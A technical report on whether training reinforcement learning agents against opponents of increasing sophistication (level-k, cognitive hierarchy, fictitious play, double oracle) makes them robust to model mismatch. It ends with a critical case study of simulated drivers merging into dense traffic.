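# Training reinforcement learning agents against opponents of increasing sophistication, and whether it makes them robust to model mismatch

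## Levels of reasoning, best responses and model mismatch

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that earned more reward. Many tasks we want agents to do involve other people or programs, such as a rival in a board game, a partner in a card game, or drivers in the next lane. An agent can do badly when these others behave differently from those it met in training.

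One proposed remedy is an opponent curriculum, in which training runs in stages and a new agent at each stage learns against agents from earlier stages. The series starts from a crude policy, often random or written by hand, where a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The hope is that an agent trained against opponents of increasing sophistication will cope better with model mismatch, meaning a difference between the agents or dynamics in training and those in deployment. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" for any other agent in the environment, including teammates. This report does the same, and the mathematics below applies equally to opponents and teammates.

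### Markov games and best responses

The usual formal model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of players, a transition function $T$, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. At every step, all players choose their actions simultaneously and each receives a reward. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all players' actions. For cars merging onto a motorway, the state would include every car's position and speed, and $T$ would describe the physics of the vehicles.

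Suppose now that the learner is player $i$ and that everyone else follows a policy that no longer changes. Write $\pi_{-i}(s, a_{-i})$ for the probability that the others jointly take actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. To the learner, their choices are one more source of chance, and it is possible to average over them:

$$\tilde T(s, a_i, s') = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(s, a_{-i})\, T(s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')$$

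Averaging the rewards over the others' actions in the same way leaves a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem of reinforcement learning, with states, one player's actions, transitions and rewards. Any algorithm for such problems can be used. (If the others remember the past or hold hidden cards, the learner faces a single-agent problem with hidden information, which is harder but also familiar.) The solution is a best response, meaning a policy that earns the highest expected return, the sum of rewards over time, against those particular opponents. With neural networks and limited computing time, the learner finds only an approximate best response.

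All of this depends on the other agents' policies staying fixed. If the others are learning too, $\tilde T$ changes while the learner is estimating it, and the guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this problem as a moving target. Self-play, in which an agent trains against its own current policy, always has this problem because every update to the agent also changes its opponent. A curriculum of frozen earlier agents avoids it within each stage.

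*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) models two people who leave a room through different doors without colliding with each other or obstacles. Starting from a given level-0 policy, the algorithm computes a level-1 policy for each person against the other's level-0 policy, then a level-2 policy against level 1, and so on up to a chosen maximum. Each pass is a single-agent optimisation because the other person's policy is already known. The simulated people respond softly, meaning that an action's probability rises with its estimated value, so a slightly worse action remains fairly likely.

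A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each player's policy is a best response to all the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. Equilibrium is the natural standard for judging a policy, but an equilibrium policy can be a poor choice against opponents whose play is far from equilibrium.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

The idea of increasing sophistication level by level comes from behavioural game theory, the experimental study of how people play games. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people each name a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks. When the fraction is two thirds, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because in any other outcome whoever named the highest number would have done better with a lower one.

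Nagel's model of how people actually play starts from 50, the average of numbers picked at random. A player who expects the others to guess randomly guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects the others to have reasoned that far guesses 22.2, and one more step of reasoning gives 14.8. In this model, called level-$k$ reasoning, a level-0 player does not think about the others, and a level-$k$ player gives a best response to level $k-1$, which in this game is to guess $50 \times (2/3)^k$.

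The 67 people who played the two-thirds version averaged 36.73 in the first round, and none of them guessed 0. Almost half of the guesses were near the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, reached a similar view using games in which two players each have three options. Their data supported a family of five types with limited reasoning and rejected a type with rational expectations, whose beliefs about the other players are correct. In a later survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) put most people at levels 1 to 3 and hardly any at level 0. In their account, level 0 exists mainly in the minds of other players, as the naive guess from which their reasoning starts. They find that the choice of level 0 strongly affects the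 predictions for the levels above, even when nobody plays at level 0. This is also a warning for designers of training curricula, who have to choose an actual program as the level-0 policy.

The table assumes a large crowd whose members all reason at the same level. It gives the distance between each possible guess and the number that would win.

| Guess | Crowd at level 0 | Crowd at level 1 | Crowd at level 2 | Crowd at level 3 |
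|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (50) | 16.7 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 40.1 |
| Level 1 (33.3) | 0 | 11.1 | 18.5 | 23.5 |
| Level 2 (22.2) | 11.1 | 0 | 7.4 | 12.3 |
| Level 3 (14.8) | 18.5 | 7.4 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Equilibrium (0) | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 |

A higher level of reasoning is an improvement only against opponents at the right level for it. Each level guesses exactly right against the level directly below it and wrong against every other. Level 3 does worse than level 2 against beginners, and the equilibrium guess of 0 does worse than level 3 against all four crowds. Real crowds are mixed, but a higher level can still do worse against them. Two thirds of Nagel's first-round average is about 24.5. Level 2 would have missed that by about two points, and level 3 would have missed it by more than level 1. A player who had worked the game out fully and guessed 0 would have been barely closer than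 one who guessed 50. When the same groups played four rounds, their guesses fell towards 0, but 0 was still never the best reply to the others' guesses.

### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-k player is oddly sure that everyone else sits exactly one step below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced that belief with a spread over all lower levels. They assume that the share of players at level $h$ follows a Poisson distribution, $f(h) = e^{-\tau}\tau^h/h!$, where $\tau$ is the average level. A level-$k$ player knows the relative sizes of the groups below and ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as far or further:

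$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad h = 0, \dots, k-1$$

With $\tau = 1.5$, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting new games, a level 1 player still guesses 33.3, because only level 0 is beneath it. A level 2 player assumes that levels 0 and 1 occur in the ratio 1 to 1.5, which gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. It therefore expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses two thirds of that, about 26.7. Level 3 players guess 23.9 and level 4 players guess 22.8. At higher levels the guesses settle near 22.3 instead of approaching 0, because very high levels are so rare that adding them hardly changes the mixture. If the population really has this distribution, the winning number is also about 22.3.

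Camerer and colleagues had another reason to prefer mixtures. They studied a game in which players decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. If each level responds only to the level directly below it, odd levels enter when there is room for more than half the players and stay out when there is room for fewer. Even levels do the opposite, and this alternation continues no matter how many levels are added.

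Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy are the two ends of a single scale. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula in which a level-$k$ player weights each lower level $h$ in proportion to $p^{k-h} f(h)$. Setting $p = 1$ gives the cognitive hierarchy. As $p$ approaches 0, all the weight moves to level $k-1$, which gives the level-k model. At $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player in the guessing game chooses 25.

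The designer of an opponent curriculum faces the same choice. The population consists of the policies stored from earlier stages, and the opponent mixture gives the probability of training against each one. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives iterated best response, the training counterpart of level-k. If the probability is spread over the whole population, the result is closer to the cognitive hierarchy, although the designer chooses the weights, whereas Camerer and colleagues could fit theirs to data on people.

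### Four kinds of mismatch and how to test for them

"Robust to model mismatch" can mean several things, and an agent that withstands one kind of change may fail badly under another.

The mildest model mismatch keeps the kind of opponent but changes its parameters, as when a simulated driver leaves a smaller gap than any driver in training did. Human players in the guessing game can differ in the same way. In the data that Camerer and colleagues assembled, 20 chief executives guessed 37.9 on average and 136 game theorists guessed 19.1. The same model describes both groups, with $\tau$ at 1.0 for the executives and 3.7 for the theorists. A player tuned to the executives would have guessed about 25, well above the winning number of about 13 among the theorists.

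Researchers test for this with held-out opponents, which are used only for evaluation. Studies with explicit levels often add a table of every level against every level, like the one above. Each level trained against the one below, so a good score in that matchup is expected, and the other matchups are more informative. Even good scores throughout the table are limited evidence of robustness to other opponents, because every agent in it was built from the same level-0 policy with the same training code.

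An agent may also have to deal with people or with agents from someone else's training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is difficult with a small game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score the maximum of 1. Agents from separate runs settle on different levers and usually get nothing when paired, since the chance of a match among nine identical levers is one in nine. The sensible choice for agents that haven't trained together is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but training that rewards only the team's own score will never select it.

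Cross-play measures this. Researchers train the same method several times from different random seeds, pair agents that never met in training, and put the scores in a matrix. If $J_{ij}$ is the score when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$, then for $S$ runs the loss from playing with strangers is the average on the diagonal minus the average off it:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}$$

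In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and the top score is 25, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method of the time. The agents scored 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with one another (cross-play). The team's remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the card colours during training so that conventions based on arbitrary labels no longer help. It raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra prediction task. Scores with training partners stayed at about 24 throughout, so neither the problem nor the improvement could be seen from them.

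*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) partly tests how well cross-play stands in for play with real strangers. The researchers built 22 variants of the code for other-play, as if separate teams had each written their own, and trained eight agents with each variant on a cooperative game called Yokai. Half of the variants played too weakly to be useful. Among the remaining eleven, pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 and pairs from different variants averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. For this algorithm in this game, a new random seed is a fair substitute for another team's code. The result may not hold for other algorithms and games, and the experiment included no partners trained by a different method.

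Agents can score much lower with partners built by a different method than with partners from other runs of their own. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports three scores for other-play agents in three-player Hanabi: 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs of the same method, and 12.18 with a separately built test partner called Clone Bot. Other agents are an even poorer substitute for human partners. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with two bots. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it averaged 9.15 with the humans, while the other-play bot averaged 15.75. A low cross-play score is strong evidence that an agent will fail with unfamiliar partners, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it will succeed, especially if the agents tested together are nearly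 identical.

**Adversaries that come afterwards.** A finished policy, once deployed, stands still, and that makes it a target. By the argument from Markov games above, anyone who can play against it often enough can treat it as part of the environment and train a best response to it. Exploitability measures how much the worst such opponent could gain. In a two-player game where one side's win is the other's loss, write $u(\pi, \sigma)$ for the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and $v^*$ for the payoff that equilibrium play guarantees. Then:

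$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses each option with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0. The second player cannot lose on average but also only breaks even against the first, so low exploitability does not guarantee a good score against the opponents a player actually faces.

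In small games a computer can find the minimum exactly. In large ones researchers train a new adversary against the frozen policy and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. A successful attack therefore shows that the policy is exploitable, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was too weak or had too little training. Exploitability is also of little use as a measure in cooperative games, because no policy does well with the worst possible partner, who sabotages the game.

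**Changed physics.** Finally, the transition function $T$ may change while the other agents stay the same. A robot trained in simulation may be heavier than its simulated model, or the floor may be more slippery. The standard test varies one physical quantity at a time, usually the mass of a body part or the friction of the ground, across a range that extends beyond the training value, and records the return at each setting without further training.

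Practice against opponents may help a robot cope with a slippery floor because the learner experiences only the averaged transition function $\tilde T$, which combines the physics with the opponents' behaviour. An opponent that pushes the robot's leg can therefore have much the same effect as a change in friction. The similarity is limited by what the opponent can do, so one that can only push a leg for a moment cannot reproduce the effect of making the whole robot permanently heavier.

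## Why earlier opponents might help, and where the argument stops

An agent that has trained against its predecessors will, once deployed, meet somebody else. The argument that its training should still help goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that does well against every stored opponent also does well against any mixture of them.
2. It does nearly as well against a newcomer who plays almost like one of them.
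3. A sensible opponent mixture makes it good against the opponents that matter most.
4. If it remembers the game so far, it can work out whom it is facing and adapt.

All four steps hold in some form, but none of them reaches far beyond the opponents in the population.

### What a population guarantees

Suppose a policy $\pi$ earns an average return of at least $c$ against every member of the population. At the start of each episode, someone draws member $i$ with probability $\sigma_i$ and lets it play until the end. The expected return is then

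$$\sum_i \sigma_i\, u(\pi, \pi_i) \;\ge\; c \sum_i \sigma_i = c$$

because an average of numbers that are all at least $c$ cannot be less than $c$. The probabilities can be anything, and the agent need not know them. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, show that the worst distribution over a finite set of partners is exactly as bad as the worst single partner. A designer who has no idea how common each type of opponent will be can therefore look at the lowest score in the population.

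Because the opponent is drawn once per episode, an agent that does well against every mixture of the population can still lose to an opponent that switches between members' strategies mid-episode. Suppose a game is two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the population has one opponent who always plays rock and one who always plays paper. An agent that opens with paper, then plays whatever beats the opponent's first move, scores 2 against the rock player and 1 against the paper player, so it averages at least 1 against any per-episode mixture of the two. But against an opponent who opens with paper and switches to rock, it ties and then loses, for a total of −1.

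The argument does not extend to opponents outside the set, however strong the ones inside it were. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) gave an early demonstration, using a game between an attacker and a defender whose optimal play is known. Defenders trained against an optimal attacker did worse against an attacker with a different strategy, probably because a perfect opponent steers the game through a narrow range of positions and the learner gets no practice in the rest. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues similarly warn in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that best responses to equilibrium play may not generalise to parts of a game that equilibrium play never reaches.

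### Opponents that are almost familiar

The second step needs a measure of how similar two opponents are. The usual one is total variation distance, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over actions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. If one driver gives way 70% of the time and another 69%, the distance is 0.01.

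Suppose the newcomer's distribution is within $e$ of a training opponent's in every situation, an episode has $H$ opponent decisions, and returns lie between 0 and $R$. To find out how much the agent can lose, imagine two episodes side by side, one with each opponent, using the same random numbers for the agent and the environment. A standard result, which *MINT* (2026) states as the coupling lemma, is that one can draw the two opponents' actions jointly so that they differ with probability at most $e$. As long as the opponents have agreed so far, both episodes are in the same state, and the next pair of actions again agrees with probability at least $1-e$. The chance that they agree all the way through is therefore at least $(1-e)^H$. (*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the same reasoning to limit the damage when a learner changes its own policy.) If the opponents never disagree,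 the returns are identical. If they do, the returns can differ by at most $R$. So

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; R\,\bigl(1-(1-e)^H\bigr)$$

This guarantee is weak. With $e = 0.01$ and $H = 80$, it allows a loss of $0.55R$. To guarantee a loss of at most $0.1R$ over the same 80 decisions, $e$ would have to be about 0.0013. The bound is weaker still if the agent's own policy has also changed, perhaps because it kept learning after deployment. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) gives a formula for combining two chances of disagreement, $a$ and $b$, into a total of at most $a + b - ab$ per decision. If both are 0.01, the guarantee allows a loss of $0.80R$.

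In some games the loss equals the formula's bound. This happens, for example, when the whole return depends on the opponent never pressing a certain button, and the new opponent presses it with probability 0.01 at every decision. In most games the loss is smaller. If the reward arrives in 80 equal parts, for instance, the agent keeps the parts it received before the first disagreement, and the same argument limits the loss to $0.32R$.

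The more serious problem is that opponents at different levels are usually not close in this sense. In the guessing game, a level-1 player always guesses 33.3 and a level-2 player always guesses 22.2. Their total variation distance is 1, so the bound allows a total loss. The second step can cover a driver who brakes slightly more often than those in training, but not one with a new style of driving.

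Training against earlier opponents also doesn't protect the agent from someone who studies it. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that a best response to a slightly wrong model of an opponent does only slightly worse against that opponent, but may be highly exploitable by others. An opponent could even play one way at first to invite such a response, then switch to exploit it.

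### The sampling rule decides what "robust" means

Policy A scores 1.0 against an easy opponent and 0.2 against a hard one, while policy B scores 0.7 against both. If training draws the two opponents equally often, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.7, so training favours B. Training favours A once the easy opponent appears in more than 62.5% of episodes. At 80%, for example, A averages 0.84. A designer who cares only about the worst matchup would choose B whatever the shares, but a paper could describe either policy as robust, depending on how it weighs the two matchups.

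Villin and colleagues tested several rules for choosing training partners in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The training population was nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. One learner met all nine equally often. For a second, the algorithm kept shifting the mixture towards the partners that learner scored worst with. For a third, it kept shifting towards the partners with the largest regret, which is the gap between the learner's score and the best score possible with that partner. Two more learners trained only with their current or past selves. The table gives results with 512 held-out partners, all random variations on the nine strategies.

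| Training partners | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strategies, equal shares | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Nine strategies, weighted to the worst score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Nine strategies, weighted to the largest regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Past selves, equal shares | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Current self only | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| None (random moves) | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

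The same nine partners produced quite different players, depending on how training was divided among them. Equal shares produced a policy that does something like cooperate until the other player defects. Weighting by the worst score produced a policy that mostly defects, because the worst partner always defects. That policy had a regret of 9.00 because it got too little practice with cooperators to learn how to play with them.

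The two learners that trained with themselves did worse than random moves on all three measures. They earned the average score of all their copies, which makes cooperation attractive. Their worst scores were near 0, which is what a player gets for cooperating with a committed defector. This is only a toy game, but it suggests that a curriculum of many past selves doesn't help if none of them behaved like the new opponent.

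Villin and colleagues also tried these rules with neural networks on a cooking game for two players. With held-out partners, weighting towards the worst partners gave an average score of 195.7 and a worst score of 66.0, against 151.4 and 33.6 for equal weighting. It also had the better average with the training partners, 266.9 against 209.7, even though equal weighting should maximise that average. The learner trained with equal weighting therefore can't have reached its best response within the training budget. At least part of the gain must have come from more useful practice, which the guarantees for worst-case training don't cover.

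Practice against weak opponents can also waste training time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared self-play with training against earlier checkpoints in the card game Big 2. On a limited training budget, training against checkpoints gave slightly worse results. The paper attributes this to the learner spending part of its time on mistakes it already knew how to beat, and leaves open whether the variety would help in a longer run.

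### Remembering the game so far

An agent with memory can work out which opponent it faces instead of settling on one compromise between A and B. Suppose the easy opponent makes an aggressive move 10% of the time and the hard one 60% of the time. If the agent starts out thinking both are equally likely and then sees three aggressive moves in a row, by Bayes' rule it should be 99.5% sure that it faces the hard one. If it had started out 80% sure that it faced the easy one, it should still end up 98% sure that it faces the hard one. An agent that recognises its opponent this quickly could score close to 1.0 against the easy opponent and 0.7 against the hard one, and the training mixture would matter much less.

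Networks can learn to do this without anyone programming Bayes' rule into them. In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) trained a network with memory against random mixtures of the opponents in a population. In a small bidding game where they could compute the exact best response, the network came close to it when told the mixture. In a larger game, the network did well even when it started by treating all opponents as equally likely, whereas playing the equilibrium mixture was sometimes far from the best choice.

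The candidates still come from training, though, so an unfamiliar opponent will look like whichever familiar one best fits its moves, even if the fit is poor. The player who switched from paper to rock shows the harm this can do. Opponents can also exploit the way an agent adapts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against randomly generated fixed strategies. The agents learned to identify a strategy and respond well to it within a single episode. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new adversary against it. The adversary learned to extort it, behaving so that the frozen agent's best adaptation was to cooperate on unfair terms. When learning agents trained against both one another and the fixed strategies, their attempts at extortion pushed them towards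 mutual cooperation, but a frozen agent cannot learn to resist.

### Rock-paper-scissors under three rules

So far the population has been a given. An opponent curriculum has to build one, and the way it does so can defeat the purpose. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to follow by hand. Start with a policy that always plays rock, and at each stage add a best response to some mixture of the policies found so far. (If two responses are equally good, take the one that the previous stage did not add.)

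| Stage | Response to the newest policy | Response to all past policies equally | Response to the equilibrium mixture so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | rock | rock | rock |
| 2 | paper | paper | paper |
| 3 | scissors | paper | scissors |
| 4 | rock | scissors | nothing gains, stop |
| 5 | paper | scissors | |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | |

Responding to the newest policy is iterated best response, which cycles here, so the agent at stage 4 is the same as the agent at stage 1. A graph of each agent's results against its predecessor would still show unbroken progress, because every policy beats the one before it.

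Responding to all past policies equally is fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951. The individual policies still cycle, but the population becomes more balanced. After 12 stages it contains four rocks, five papers and three scissors. A player who picks one of these policies at random for each game is nearly unexploitable, since the best counter gains only 1/12 of a point per game on average. After $t$ stages, this gain is $1/t$.

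The last column shows the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. At each stage it finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to the policies in the population. With only rock in the population, the equilibrium is to play rock. With rock and paper, it is to always play paper, which never loses to either. With all three, it is to play each one third of the time. No response gains anything against that mixture, so the algorithm stops. Lanctot and colleagues observe that the algorithm has to list every option in this game because the only equilibrium uses them all. Their own method, policy-space response oracles, is a deep-learning version that can follow any of the three rules by changing only the opponent mixture.

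Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, stress that in two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play and double oracle reach equilibrium only as an average or a mixture of policies. To use this result, a player draws one stored policy at the start of each game and keeps it to the end. Deploying only the latest best response is simpler, since it is a single network, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

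In rock-paper-scissors, using a single policy from fictitious play instead of the mixture is always a mistake. The twelfth policy, for example, always plays paper, so it loses every game to scissors, while the mixture it belongs to is almost safe from exploitation. More training does not help, because rock, paper and scissors all earn exactly zero on average against a perfectly balanced mixture. A learner therefore has no incentive to randomise and may well settle on one of them.

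Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, found signs that keeping the population can matter as much as the training rule. One of their test games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players each spread ten coins over three areas and the larger pile wins each area. The final agent from self-play did worse than the populations from the other methods. But when the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced and treated them as a population, it slightly outperformed both the equal-shares and the equilibrium rule. In their other game, the same change narrowed the gap without closing it.

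### Cycles and the number of opponents

A game is transitive if, whenever player A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and its margin against agent $w$ is $f(v) - f(w)$. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others.

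When the chance of winning depends only on ratings, opponents of increasing sophistication suit a learner well. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 800 points above an opponent wins about 99% of the time. A small improvement in that player's skill changes the expected result about 25 times less than it would against an equal, so the player has very little signal to learn from. A curriculum keeps the opponents close to the learner's level. Because ratings rule out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a learner that beats the newest opponent also beats all the earlier ones.

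That inference fails when strategies form a cycle, and a designer may be unable to tell that they do. In a population of only rock and paper, rock looks like a beginner and paper like an expert until somebody discovers scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems simply worse than another may always turn out to be part of a cycle that nobody has seen in full.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, worked out how many opponents it takes to get past the cycles. Their simplest model divides a game's strategies into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. If the population is at least as large as the widest layer, repeatedly finding a new policy that beats every member must eventually lead to a higher layer. A smaller population can keep cycling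 within the same layer. They expect the layers to be narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play, like the spinning top in the title.

The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player spells out an identification number with stones on its own half of the board, reads the opponent's number, and then plays to win or lose according to a prearranged table. No sensible player would do this, so the result mostly shows that covering every possible strategy is infeasible. A curriculum has to rely on its learners sticking to reasonable strategies. Starting from a strong policy, such as one that imitates human experts, should help because training then begins above the widest part.

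Their experiments were more encouraging. For each of a range of real games, they built about 1,000 players of varied strength, then repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a small population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which depended on the game, nearly all of them climbed to the best player. No population size worked in an artificial game made only of cycles, while a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) repeated the test with data from real chess play. Larger groups of mutually cycling strategies generally needed larger populations, but the relationship was not exact.

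Double oracle can need an enormous number of stages even in a game without cycles. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which two players each name a number, and the larger one wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The best response to any population is at most one more than the largest number in it, so the largest number rises by at most one per stage. With 20-bit numbers, there are about a million possible values, and the expected number of stages from a random start is of that order. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice tens or hundreds of stages have usually been enough, even in very large games. But each stage is a complete reinforcement learning run, so even a hundred stages require a lot of compute.

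## Merging into dense traffic: drivers trained level by level

A driver merging in a traffic jam may never find a large gap, so another driver has to give way. Whether anyone does depends partly on what the merging driver does first. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) used an opponent curriculum to train simulated drivers for this situation. They claimed that this promotes policies that are "robust to model discrepancies".

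### The level-0 driver

The simulated road has two lanes of slow traffic, with gaps of 1 to 6 metres between cars. A broken-down car blocks one lane, so drivers behind it have to move into the other lane within a short distance.

The level-0 driver follows hand-written rules. Its speed control extends the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

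Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the gap it needs for safety. On an empty road the car accelerates at up to $a$ until it nears its desired speed, and the exponent $\delta$ controls how late it eases off. As the gap shrinks towards $s^*$, the last term cancels the acceleration, and if the gap shrinks further the car brakes. Bouton and colleagues added a rule that the driver yields with probability $c$ when another car enters its yield zone. Separate rules determine when the driver changes lanes.

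Even the first learner trains against varied drivers, because the simulator draws each level-0 driver's parameters at random. It draws $c$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so some drivers hardly ever yield and others nearly always do. It also draws a desired speed between 2 and 5 metres per second, a minimum gap between 1 and 2 metres, and several other parameters.

### Five levels and two tasks

A learning driver observes its own motion and the relative positions and speeds of up to eight nearby cars. It does not observe their accelerations or how willing they are to yield. Every half second it picks one of six actions, each combining a desired speed (0, 3 or 5 metres per second) with either staying in the lane or changing it. The car-following formula then turns the chosen speed into an acceleration, so the driver doesn't have to learn to brake for the car ahead. Bouton and colleagues included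 no similar safeguard for lane changes, because requiring a safe gap would have made most merges impossible.

The reward is +1 for passing the blocked car and −1 for a collision. A merging driver also earns 0.01 for being in the open lane, and every driver loses 0.001 for each metre per second of difference between its speed and a target speed. The drivers learn through deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and the driver takes the action with the highest estimate.

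At stage $k$, the simulator draws the level of every other driver uniformly from 0 to $k-1$. Drivers at odd levels learn to merge and those at even levels learn to keep their lane, while level-0 drivers appear in both lanes. Each new level starts with the network weights of the previous level with the same task, so level 3 begins as a copy of level 1. Each level took about an hour to train on a single processor.

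| Level | Task | Levels met in the blocked lane | Levels met in the open lane | Hours of practice at the task, including inherited practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | merge | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | keep lane | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | merge | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | keep lane | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| 5 | merge | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 4 | 3 |

The opponent mixture is closer to a cognitive hierarchy with equal weights, although Bouton and colleagues call this level-k. The equal weights make the most difference at the highest levels. Under the Poisson formula of Camerer and colleagues with $\tau = 1.5$, a level-5 player would expect 5% of the others to be at level 4, whereas the simulator here draws level 4 a fifth of the time.

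### The level-by-level test

Bouton and colleagues then tested drivers of each level in traffic of each level, running 500 simulations per combination with 50 other cars in each. Level-$k$ traffic contains drivers of every level up to and including $k$. A merge counted as a success if the driver reached the open lane and stayed there for five seconds. The other possible outcomes were a collision and a time-out, declared after more than 40 seconds in the original lane.

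The hand-written driver did badly, probably because its lane-changing rules were designed for sparse traffic. Levels 1, 3 and 5 succeeded more than 90% of the time in every kind of traffic. Levels 3 and 5 did better than level 1 in higher-level traffic, even with drivers they had not met in training. Training against all lower levels had the opposite result in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Level 5 added little to level 3. Every learned policy collided in more than 2% of simulations, far too often for a real car. Bouton and colleagues suggest adding an emergency braking system and improving the reward.

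With 500 simulations and a success rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

or about 2.6 percentage points either way. For the difference between two such rates it is about 3.7 points. Small differences between levels 3 and 5 could therefore easily be luck. The margin also covers only the luck of the test simulations. Bouton and colleagues trained one policy per level, and a second training run with a different random seed might have come out better or worse.

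### Other explanations for the improvement

The merging drivers differ in how long they practised as well as in whom they practised with. Level 1, which Bouton and colleagues treat as standard reinforcement learning, had one hour of merging practice, level 3 had two, and level 5 had three. A fair comparison would include a driver with three hours of practice in level-0 traffic alone, but the study reports no such control. The small gain from level 3 to level 5 doesn't show whether practice or opponents caused the improvement, since both can have diminishing returns.

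A second missing control is training against a wider range of level-0 drivers. These drivers already varied, but the designer could have added others, such as drivers who brake at random or ignore the car beside them. If that worked as well as the curriculum, the extra levels would be unnecessary.

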